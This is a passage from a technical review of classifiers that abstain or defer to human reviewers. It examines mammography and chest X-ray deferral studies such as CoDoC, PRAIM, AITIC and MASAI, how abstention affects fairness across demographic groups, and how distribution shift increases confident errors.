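Here f(z, flagged | disease) is how often a patient with the disease has score z and is flagged by a clinician. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity. Clinicians help in this range by catching disease the model would miss, and do harm by raising false alarms. Above the cut-off, they help by clearing healthy patients and do harm by clearing ill ones.

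Suppose that scores just below the cut-off include 10% of the patients with cancer and 5% of the healthy ones, and that clinicians flag 70% of the first group and 10% of the second. Deferring these cases raises sensitivity by 7 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.5 points, so CoDoC defers them if sensitivity and specificity are weighted equally. Suppose also that very low scores include 1% of the patients with cancer and 40% of the healthy ones, and that clinicians flag 50% of the first group and 4% of the second. Deferring these cases would raise sensitivity by 0.5 points but lower specificity by 1.6, so CoDoC keeps the model's answer.

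CoDoC usually accepts very low and very high scores and defers those in the middle. It is a simple form of expert-aware deferral, since the limits depend on the clinicians' record as well as the model's. But it can't distinguish between two scans with the same score, even if one is much easier for a person to read.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms taken at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. The test set covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. A follow-up this long can include cancers the original readers missed.

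| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false positives | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The model alone was worse than double reading on both measures, yet the combination could beat double reading on both. The headline result is that CoDoC cut false positives by 25% at the same miss rate and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%, from 2.1 readings per scan to 0.7. (The specificities in the table imply a smaller fall in false positives, of about a fifth.)

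The setting that found more cancers also raised false alarms from 3.9% to 4.9% of healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues classed its specificity as noninferior, meaning not worse by more than a chosen margin, which they set at 0.05. That margin is generous for a programme in which one extra false alarm per 100 healthy women is a considerable burden.

They also tried CoDoC at a New York hospital system with another developer's model. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and cut readings by 53%. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by about three percentage points. They had just 26 cancers for tuning, so many pairs of thresholds fit the tuning cases equally well, and CoDoC's smoothing worked better on new cases than a direct search for the best pair. On larger datasets, the two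 approaches performed nearly identically.

#### Where deferral could not help

CoDoC's results on tuberculosis show that some models gain nothing from deferral. The data came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Each had a chest X-ray and an Xpert test, a genetic test for tuberculosis. In the simulated workflow, a suspicious X-ray would lead to an Xpert test, so fewer false positives would save tests. Dvijotham and colleagues used half the cases to train CoDoC and the other half to test it with five commercial systems.

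| System | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with CoDoC | Specificity alone | Specificity with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| Manufacturer 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| Manufacturer 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| Manufacturer 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| Manufacturer 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for the systems from manufacturers 1, 2 and 3, with almost the same sensitivity. For the two most accurate systems, specificity rose but sensitivity fell by at least a percentage point, and the researchers found no overall improvement.

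To see whether a better rule could have helped these two systems, Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and allowed it up to ten ranges of scores for deferral. Even with these advantages, it barely improved on the two systems alone. The radiologists were not reliably better than the systems at any score level, so no rule that used only those scores could have gained much. A hospital with past readings and outcomes could run the same check before it buys or builds a deferral system.

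All of these results come from old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research "purely theoretical" and say it was not done in real clinical settings. The calculations assume that clinicians would decide deferred cases as they did when they read every scan, but the experiments on human reviewers give reason to doubt this.

### Decision referral

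Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a similar system, which they call decision referral, in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Radiologists decide the cases where the model's score falls between two thresholds, without seeing the model's prediction. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best trade-off on validation data, where the model's confident answers had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 98%.

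They then simulated the system on records of 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data. A single radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%, while the model alone had 84.6% and 91.3%. Decision referral was 2.6 percentage points more sensitive than the radiologist and 1.0 point more specific. It correctly cleared 63.0% of examinations without a radiologist.

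This comparison is with one radiologist before any consensus conference, not with the full double-reading process. The only cancers in the data were ones that double reading had caught at screening, so the simulation couldn't show how the system would handle cancers that both radiologists had missed. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

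### PRAIM

The PRAIM study used a version of decision referral in Germany's national breast screening programme, but radiologists remained in charge of every scan. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues report the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which covers 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's software.

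The software tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious scans, which the radiologist first read without help. If the radiologist judged one normal, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. It showed no result for the scans in between. Radiologists could still read the scans tagged normal and recall those women, so the software decided no cases by itself.

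Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the gain in detection probably came from the safety net, a form of AI help in reading whose alerts prompt radiologists to reconsider a decision they have already made. Radiologists accepted these alerts 1,077 times, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. Those cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the whole difference in detection between the groups.

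The one extra cancer found per 1,000 women includes 0.6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never have become dangerous, and treating those harms women without benefiting them. Eisemann and colleagues say it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how far the extra detections prevent later cancers.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and some preferred it for scans tagged normal and an ordinary viewer for the rest. This left more cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it, and statistical adjustment more than doubled the difference. Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment in several ways, including a placebo analysis that should have found no effect and found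 almost none. The result may well be right, but it depends more on the statistical model than the result of a randomised trial would.

#### What if nobody had read the normal scans?

The often-quoted workload reduction of 56.7% is hypothetical. It comes from a later calculation in which Eisemann and colleagues assumed that nobody read the 56.7% of scans that the software had tagged normal. Under this assumption, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15.0% lower.

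The calculation removes everything radiologists found in the scans that the software tagged as normal. The AI group had 154,891 such scans. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women scanned and found 20 cancers. If these scans had gone unread, the programme would have missed one known cancer for about every 7,700 scans and avoided about 95 recalls for each cancer missed.

Leaving the scans tagged normal unread could miss more than the 20 cancers found among them in the AI group, because the tag may have made radiologists less careful. In the comparison group, radiologists didn't see the tags and found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans that the software would have called normal, nearly twice the AI group's rate. At that higher rate, the AI group would have had about 36 cancers among its normal scans. The numbers are small and the groups differed, so this is weak evidence that the tag caused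 any misses. Neither group's count includes cancers that the software and the radiologists both missed.

Radiologists saved some time during the study, spending an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged normal and 67 seconds on other scans.

### AITIC

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy that leaves low-risk scans unread. The trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026), included 31,301 women who came for routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. Some had an ordinary digital mammogram, and others had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast.

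Software called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. The AI strategy classified scores of 1 to 7 as normal without a radiologist. Two radiologists read the examinations with scores of 8 to 10, with the software's help. The standard strategy was double reading of every examination without AI. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives these results:

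| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations left unread | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy reduced the workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also recalled 14.8% more women (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The recall rate did not meet the trial's noninferiority limit, which was a relative increase of at most 5%. In absolute terms, the AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers.

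#### Separating abstention from AI help

AITIC combined an abstain option with AI help for radiologists, but the effects of the two can be separated in its results. Both strategies found the same 174 cancers, the standard strategy found another 24, and the AI strategy found another 54. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in scans that no radiologist read under that strategy, and 13 were in scans that radiologists read with the software's help.

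The AI strategy missed 11 known cancers by leaving scans unread, or one for every 1,800 unread scans. On the scans that radiologists read under both strategies, it found 54 cancers that standard reading missed and missed 13 that standard reading found, a gain of 41. Subtracting the 11 missed on unread scans leaves a net gain of 30, which came entirely from the supported reading. Some of the 41 may reflect ordinary variation between readings, or the higher proportion of cancers in the set the radiologists read.

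All the extra recalls came from supported reading too, because the AI strategy could not recall anyone whose scan it left unread. Under that strategy, radiologists recalled about 15% of the women whose scans they read. Recalls rose only with ordinary mammography, where detection also rose, by 1.6 per 1,000. With tomosynthesis, both rates stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%. However, 9 of the 11 cancers in unread scans were in tomosynthesis examinations, so the strategy missed some cancers there even though the overall detection rate was stable.

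ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with Transpara, the company's own product, to 54 missed without AI. But the AI strategy missed 24 cancers in total, which is the number to compare with 54. The company also states that autonomous use of Transpara is not cleared by the US regulator or covered by its European certificate.

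#### Cancers that both strategies missed

AITIC had a paired design, in which every examination went through both strategies, so a difference in results couldn't come from one group happening to have more cancers. Two radiologists read every scan under the standard strategy, including those that the AI strategy left unread, so no woman depended on the software alone.

A paired design can't reveal cancers that both strategies missed. A woman whom neither strategy recalled had no further tests, so any cancer would be found only through symptoms or at a later screening. The 11 known cancers are therefore a minimum for the number in the unread scans. Follow-up could count interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, but each one would count equally against both strategies. It couldn't show how many more would have appeared if the AI strategy had been used alone, because radiologists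 had already found some of the cancers that strategy missed.

### MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Each woman received only one kind of screening, so researchers could count any later cancer under that kind and compare interval cancers between the two groups.

But in MASAI, radiologists read every scan. One radiologist read examinations with a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to Live Science's *A second set of eyes*. The software also highlighted suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader and that the workload fell by 44.3%. That is close to the 45% expected from the rule, since one reading for 90% of women and two for 10% averages 1.1 readings instead of 2. AITIC's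 strategy averaged 0.73.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The rate ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's test for noninferiority allowed an increase of up to 20%, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, narrowly met it. The 12% reduction could be due to chance, so the result doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

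Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Another 1.55 per 1,000 were known but not found by screening, which gives a sensitivity of 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. Extra detections raise sensitivity even if some of those cancers would never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues found the improvement in invasive cancers but not in cancers in situ, which makes it less likely that harmless cancers explain it.

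Ignacio Miranda Gómez, head of a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, commented on the trial in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) and described AI's role as triage and support, not as a replacement for the radiologist. The trial used one AI system and one type of machine in one country, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience.

MASAI gives good evidence that a programme can replace the second reader of low-risk scans with AI support, but not that it can also remove the first. AITIC suggests why the remaining reader may matter. Of the 11 cancers in its unread scans, 10 had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers, so a single reader might have found about half of the 11, while having no reader would have missed them all.

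The mammography studies differ in what they show about the two uses of AI:

| Study | Leaving confident cases to the model | Helping radiologists read |
|---|---|---|
| CoDoC | Simulated on past cases | Not tested |
| Decision referral | Simulated on past cases | Not tested |
| PRAIM | Later calculation, with 20 known cancers lost | Used in practice, with 204 cancers found after safety-net alerts |
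| AITIC | Compared with standard reading of the same scans, with 11 known cancers lost | Tested in the same trial, with a net gain of 41 cancers |
| MASAI | Not tested | Tested in a randomised trial, together with fewer readers |

### Reporting only confident normals

Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays is the closest medical example of a deployed abstain option. Oxipit's ChestLink writes the report itself when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In March 2022 it received a CE mark, which allows it to be sold in Europe. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a clinic in Kaunas uses it for preventive health checks. The clinic takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year.

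AuntMinnie reports that researchers tested ChestLink on 1,529 X-rays from hospitals in the Copenhagen region. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, gives the counts. ChestLink passed 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays to radiologists, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and wrongly cleared the other 10. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so it handled 130 X-rays, or 8.5% of the total, without a radiologist.

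The same result is less reassuring when measured by selective risk. Of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink cleared, 10 were abnormal, or 7.7%. The error rate was this high despite a sensitivity of 99.1% because most of these patients had abnormal X-rays and the system cleared very few X-rays overall. The study also counted chronic changes and variations in anatomy as abnormal, so an error was not necessarily dangerous.

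Preventive screening offers more room for automation, because most of the people screened are healthy. The review by Vasilev and colleagues includes their own study of 575,549 preventive X-rays in Moscow, in which software cleared 54.8%. It missed 290 abnormal X-rays, about one for every 1,100 that it cleared. The review also reports 100% specificity, which is hard to accept. Specificity would be that high only if all of the roughly 260,000 X-rays that the software did not clear, or 45% of the total, were abnormal. The review gives the usual share of abnormal chest X-rays as between 1% and 20%. The researchers may have counted an X-ray as abnormal whenever the software did not clear it.

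Only two of the 11 studies in the review followed patients' X-rays as they arrived, and Vasilev and colleagues rated five at high risk of bias. Their conclusion that these systems are ready for clinical use goes further than this evidence supports, at least for hospitals whose patients resemble those in Copenhagen. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies with sensitivities above 99% but specificities of only 28% to 67%. It adds that UK law still requires a human operator to sign each report, so hospitals there can't yet leave normal X-rays to the software.

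## Does abstention serve all groups equally?

The screening results above are averages over everyone screened, and an average can improve while results for one group get worse. An abstain option can cause this even when its score ranks cases well overall. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 cases in the running example come from a majority group and 100 from a minority group.

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
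|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Model's errors without abstaining | 68 (7.6%) | 12 (12%) | 80 (8%) |
| Cases the classifier keeps | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Errors among the kept cases | 5 (0.8%) | 9 (15%) | 14 (2%) |
| Deferral rate | 29% | 40% | 30% |

The overall error rate falls from 8% to 2%, but the minority's rises from 12% to 15%. The threshold withholds 63 of the model's 68 errors on majority cases but only 3 of its 12 on minority cases, because the model is confident in most of its minority errors. The threshold also withholds 37 correct answers on minority cases.

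### Why the gap can widen

A single rejection threshold can produce large differences in error rates between groups, a finding that Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, credit to Jones and colleagues (2020). Jones and colleagues used five datasets of images and text. In one, a network classifies celebrities' hair in photographs as blond or dark, and blond men are rare in the training data. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women may label a blond man "dark" with high confidence. Abstaining more often tended to widen the accuracy gaps that existed when no cases were rejected, and it lowered accuracy for some groups.

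Their explanation uses the margin, which is the confidence score with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. The accuracy on the remaining cases is

P(M ≥ τ) / [P(M ≥ τ) + P(M ≤ −τ)]

Suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group with an average margin of 0.25 has 60% accuracy at full coverage, and a threshold of 1 raises this to 68%. A group with an average of −0.25 falls from 40% to 32%, because most of its confident answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric distributions of roughly this shape, abstaining helps a group if the model is right about it more than half the time and hurts it otherwise. With a lopsided distribution, abstaining can lower a group's accuracy even when it starts much higher, as it does for the minority in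 the table, which starts at 88%.

Jones and colleagues then used models trained to do well on their worst group instead of on average. These models had similar accuracy across groups at full coverage, and abstaining improved the accuracy of every group. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* supports a related approach by proving that abstaining improves performance for every group if the model's score is equally informative about the correct answer in each one, a condition called sufficiency. Both approaches change how the model is trained, so neither is post-hoc.

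An abstain option will not necessarily correct an unfair model by itself. The benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstaining on uncertain cases reduced the overall error rate but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups. Methods that never abstained did best on five of its six fairness measures.

### Unequal deferral and its consequences

Groups can also differ in how often the system defers their cases. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) measured this for models that predict students' performance on a learning platform, with the overall deferral rate set at 20%. The rate was between 19% and 22% for female students, male students and those who gave no gender. It was higher for older students, at 22–29% in school years 9 to 11 compared with 15–18% in years 5 to 8. According to the paper, this isn't unfair, because no group was deferred more than the difficulty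 of its cases would explain. A school that wanted equal rates would need a separate threshold for each age group.

Deferring one group more often is harder to justify when its cases are difficult because the model lacks data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that a model's uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) illustrate this with Adult, a dataset of about 45,000 US census records used to predict high income. They sorted people into sets with identical recorded characteristics. Of the non-white people, 37% were in sets of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of the white people. The model has few similar examples to learn from when people are in such small sets, and a confidence threshold tends to defer them more often.

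Deferral methods can also send people a disproportionate share of cases from the rarer class, as in the chest X-ray tests by Pesenti and colleagues. If a disease is more common in one group, that group could have more of its cases deferred even if the model is equally accurate for both groups.

Whether more deferral is a burden depends on what follows it. It may mean weeks of waiting for a benefits claimant, or a careful second look for a patient. In Schreuder and Chzhen's view, a builder might deliberately give a disadvantaged group more human attention. But people can be prejudiced too, and Leitão and colleagues point out that this is especially likely when they can see information correlated with a protected attribute such as race or sex.

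Deferral can also reveal something about a person. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* warns that the pattern of deferrals in a loan system could leak demographic information. (An institution could also defer people on purpose because it would rather not serve them, a risk that Rabanser and Papernot call "strategic abstention".)

If reviewers in the running example err on 10% of each group's deferred cases, the majority has 31 errors in 900 cases, less than half of its original 68. The minority has 13 in 100, one more than if the model had decided every case. If reviewers err on 25% of the minority's deferred cases, its total rises to 19. An organisation that checks only the automatic answers, or only the deferral rates, would miss this last increase.

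### A separate threshold for each group

Schreuder and Chzhen's method works with any trained classifier that outputs probabilities. The builder chooses a coverage for each group and supplies unlabelled cases from each. For each group, the method finds a band of probabilities within which the system defers. The system answers positive above the band and negative below it. The method sets the bands so that every group gets its chosen coverage and the same share of positive answers among its automatic decisions (demographic parity). It aims for the fewest errors possible under these conditions.

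The parity condition can move the centre of each band away from a probability of 0.5, where it would otherwise sit. As a result, this post-hoc method can reverse the base classifier's decisions as well as withhold them. Suppose a lender's band runs from 0.55 to 0.75 for men and from 0.35 to 0.45 for women. The system then refuses a man with a probability of 0.53, whom the base classifier would have approved, and approves a woman with 0.47, whom it would have refused.

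Coverage is fairly easy to control. By Schreuder and Chzhen's formula, 10,000 unlabelled cases from each of two groups are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that each group's coverage is within 2.4 percentage points of its target. This holds however bad the base classifier is. The matching guarantee for parity is much weaker. At 80% coverage and the same sample size, it allows a group's share of positive answers to differ from the overall share by about 34 points.

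Schreuder and Chzhen got more encouraging results when they tested the method on the Adult dataset and on 1,000 German credit records, with sex as the protected attribute and deferral rates from 1% to 20%. On Adult, the rates of positive answers became nearly equal for men and women, and a moderate deferral rate was enough to match or exceed the base classifier's accuracy in both groups. On the credit records, deferring 1% of cases greatly reduced the disparity and maintained accuracy, though results varied more because the dataset was small.

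The drawback is that the system must know each person's group when it makes a decision. Parity also suits some tasks better than others. If a disease really is twice as common in one group, a hospital should not want the same share of positive results in each group. Schreuder and Chzhen also assume that whoever handles the deferred cases does so accurately and fairly, and they warn practitioners not to overlook this assumption.

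A hospital concerned about errors could set a higher confidence threshold for the minority without requiring parity. In the running example this might not help, because 9 of the classifier's 12 errors on the minority are among its confident answers, and a higher threshold might remove many correct answers before it removed those errors. Sending all 100 minority cases to reviewers with a 10% error rate would leave 10 errors instead of 13, but it would take 60 more reviews and no one in the minority would get an automatic answer.

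### Protecting each group's accuracy

Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers That Abstain Without Harm*, make each group's accuracy a condition of the method. They start with an integer programme, an optimisation over yes-or-no choices. For every training case, it decides whether to abstain and, if not, whether to reverse the base classifier's answer. It minimises the errors on the kept cases within three limits:

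- the difference between groups on a chosen fairness measure stays below a set value;
- the system abstains on no more than a set share of each group;
- each group's error rate on its kept cases is no higher than the base classifier's error rate on all of that group's cases.

The last limit would rule out the threshold in the running example, which raises the minority's error rate from 12% to 15%.

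The integer programme needs the correct answers, so it can't run on new cases. Yin and colleagues therefore train two neural networks to imitate its choices, one for abstaining and one for reversing. Both use only the case's features and the base classifier's score.

Reversing answers makes the programme's limits easier to meet. Yin and colleagues give the example of two groups with approval rates of 30% and 70%, where the rates may differ by at most 10 points and the system may abstain on at most 10% of each group. Abstaining on approvals in the second group lowers its rate only to 60%. Reversing a further 20 points of approvals brings it to 40%. In a group of 100, 20 people whom the base classifier would have approved are then refused without human review. The example does not account for accuracy, and in the full method the limit on errors favours reversing wrong answers.

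They also calculated how much a system must be allowed to abstain to keep approval rates similar across groups. Suppose the share of qualified people is 30 percentage points higher in one group than in the other, and the base classifier errs on 10% of each group. If approval rates may differ by at most 5 points, the system must be allowed to abstain on at least 5.6% of the more qualified group. If the limit is 10 points, there is no minimum. Requiring similar abstention rates in both groups raises the overall error rate.

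Yin and colleagues compared the method with two earlier ones that train a model to abstain. They tested all three on Adult, on a set of law-school records, and on COMPAS, which contains criminal defendants' records used to predict reoffending. Their method usually reduced disparities the most and lost less accuracy. Accuracy still dropped slightly for some groups, because the networks imitate the programme imperfectly. In one COMPAS setting, the network that reverses answers matched only 76% of the programme's choices on its own training data. The guarantee of no harm therefore holds strictly only for the training cases, and it covers only automatic answers. Yin and colleagues leave tests with human reviewers to future work.

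### Rejecting predictions that look unfair

A confident prediction may still need human review. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) propose a system that checks each prediction in two steps, defers such cases, and tells the reviewer why.

It first looks for a general pattern by extracting rules from held-out cases, such as "black people with a master's degree are predicted to have a low income". In an illustrative example, 90% of black people with that degree are predicted to have a low income, compared with 40% of others with it. The 50-point difference marks a group at risk of discrimination.

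If a case falls under such a rule, the system compares it with similar people. It finds the ten most similar members of a reference group, such as white men, and the ten most similar people outside that group. If the shares with a favourable outcome differ by more than 30 points, it treats the prediction as unfair. Its action then depends on the base classifier's confidence, with separate thresholds for fair and unfair predictions:

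| | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Judged fair | Use the prediction | Defer |
| Judged unfair | Defer | Reverse the prediction |

Lenders and colleagues reverse predictions that are both unfair and uncertain, which they consider probably wrong. This is the most questionable part of the design, since these cases seem to need a person most. A builder can reduce reversals by allowing more deferrals for unfairness.

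They tested the system on US census data, again predicting income, at 80% coverage. The base classifier was 78% accurate on all cases. On the kept cases, ordinary deferral by uncertainty was 83% accurate and their system was 80% accurate. The false-negative rate is the share of high earners whom the classifier labels as low earners. Ordinary deferral lowered this rate only for white men, and the rate was 40 points higher for black women than for white men, a larger gap than with no deferral. With their system, the largest gap between groups was 20 points. On criminal records from Wisconsin, their system reduced the gaps by less, but it was as accurate as ordinary deferral.

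The reasons reviewers receive can matter as much as the figures. The system deferred the cases of two black women in their thirties who worked in management and were predicted to have low incomes. Most similar white men had high incomes. In the first case, many of those men had more education and worked longer hours than the woman, so a reviewer might keep the prediction. In the second, the men had the same education and hours as the woman, so a reviewer might overrule it. Lenders and colleagues didn't test how people use these explanations. Reviewers may follow them too readily, as they sometimes follow predictions.

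The system works with any finished classifier that gives probabilities, but the builder needs labelled cases with protected attributes. The comparison with similar people also relies on the recorded outcomes. If past decisions were unfair to everyone in a small group and to the people most like them, the comparison may show no difference.

### When the data rule out both answers

O'Neill and Costello propose abstaining for a different reason. Their classifier tests whether giving the same answer to everyone with identical recorded characteristics is statistically compatible with those people's actual outcomes. It abstains if the data rule out both "yes" for everyone and "no" for everyone.

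One such set in COMPAS contains 126 men in the same age band with the same charge and criminal history, of whom 45% reoffended within two years. Three standard classifiers predicted that none would. Predicting that all would reoffend would be wrong for more than half, and giving them different predictions would be arbitrary because the records don't distinguish them.

If only 6 people are identical in the data and 3 of them reoffended, the sample is too small to rule out either answer, so the classifier predicts the one that fits the broader groups they belong to. A confidence threshold tends to abstain on people merely because few others resemble them, but this classifier doesn't.

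The classifier abstained on 9.6% of people in COMPAS, 11.3% in a bank-marketing dataset and 50.4% in Adult. The test is very strict for large sets. If 100 of 1,000 identical people have the outcome, it rules out both answers, although "no" would be right for 90% of them. A hospital that used this rule could defer many cases on which the model is usually right.

On the COMPAS cases where it did not abstain, the classifier was 77.6% accurate, compared with at most 68.7% for the standard classifiers. But O'Neill and Costello built and tested it on the same records, whereas the standard classifiers had trained on only 80% of them, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate it would be on new people. The method is also a new classifier, and it works only with data sorted into categories. A builder could use its test to decide when an existing model should abstain, but nobody has yet shown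 how well that works.

### The use of protected attributes

Schreuder and Chzhen's method gives different answers to two people with the same score because they belong to different groups. Depending on the country and the kind of decision, this may be unlawful discrimination, even if the aim is to reduce inequality. An organisation may also not know people's race or religion, and may have no right to ask.

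Using different deferral thresholds for different groups is arguably less serious than using different approval standards, because a deferral threshold only determines who decides a case. A builder could vary the deferral threshold by group without changing the approval cut-off. This argument is weaker if deferral causes long delays or if the human reviewers are harsher than the model.

Another option is to use protected attributes only during development. Yin and colleagues' networks don't take the group label as an input when they decide new cases. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) also describes a system that divides work between people and a model without needing to know a patient's group. Its practical reason is that hospitals can't count on having this information. But a network can learn to infer a person's group from other features,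 so leaving out the label doesn't guarantee equal treatment or settle the legal question.

O'Neill and Costello keep protected attributes as inputs because, they argue, removing them rarely prevents discrimination through related variables, and keeping them lets others inspect how the model uses them. An organisation that can't use these attributes can still refer whole categories of decision to people, such as every proposed refusal, whoever the applicant is.

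Even then, the organisation can't tell whether the abstain option harms anyone unless it knows the group membership of some held-out cases. In the running example, 1,000 random cases include only 60 minority cases above the threshold. Showing that the error rate for such cases is below 1% would take 299 of them with no errors, which would mean labelling about 5,000 random cases. If the organisation could select minority cases in advance, it would need to label only about 500.

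## How are the model's confident errors found and corrected?

With an abstain option, people review only the deferred cases. The classifier's confident errors, 14 in the 1,000-case example, go unnoticed until an outcome, a complaint or an audit reveals them. At the same rates, a hospital that handles 10,000 scans a week would leave 7,000 to the classifier, which would get 140 wrong.

Outcomes reveal some errors more readily than others. When the classifier wrongly flags a scan, further tests usually show that the patient is healthy. When it wrongly clears one, the hospital may not find out until the patient comes back with symptoms. Complaints also miss some errors, because people have a reason to contest a wrongful refusal of benefits but not a wrongful payment, and some never learn that the decision should have been different. An organisation that counts only the errors it hears about can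 therefore have a high error rate without knowing it.

### How distribution shift adds confident errors

The guarantees described earlier hold only while new cases resemble the held-out ones. Suppose the hospital replaces a scanner, and 2,000 of its 10,000 weekly scans now come from the new machine, whose images look slightly different. The classifier still decides 70% of the new machine's scans itself, but it gets 12% of those wrong instead of 2%.

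| | Scans the classifier keeps | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machines | 5,600 | 112 | 2% |
| New machine | 1,400 | 168 | 12% |
| All | 7,000 | 280 | 4% |

The number of confident errors has doubled, and the deferral rate is still 30%.

Changes like this are common in hospitals. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* (Lundström and Lindvall, 2022) lists updates to scanner software, changes in who comes for imaging and new recommendations about patient care. It also cites a study of three commercial systems for mammography screening, two of which had trouble maintaining their performance in new settings.

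Rabanser and Papernot tested whether abstaining still works when the test data differs from the training data. They used CIFAR-10C, which contains CIFAR-10 photographs that software has damaged to different degrees. They also used Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides for detecting cancer in which the training and test slides come from different hospitals. As the shift grew stronger, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking of the same answers would have achieved. They call the classifiers "over-confidently wrong" because abstaining no longer left only the easy cases.

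This gap is expected to widen somewhat, as in Cattelan and Silva's results on damaged images, because a classifier that makes more errors leaves more of them above the threshold, even when its confidence score separates correct answers from errors as well as before. A hospital that keeps its coverage the same will still get more confident errors.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) found a more complete failure with satellite and aerial images. They trained simple classifiers on top of 16 fixed networks, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third of five levels of cloud and 15% at the fifth. On clean images, withholding the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank towards zero as the damage increased, and for a few networks it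 became slightly negative. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, left the overconfidence under cloud essentially unchanged, and averaging five classifiers helped only partly. A person would notice the heaviest cloud at once, so the milder levels are a better guide to what could go unnoticed in use.

### Scores that allow for unfamiliar inputs

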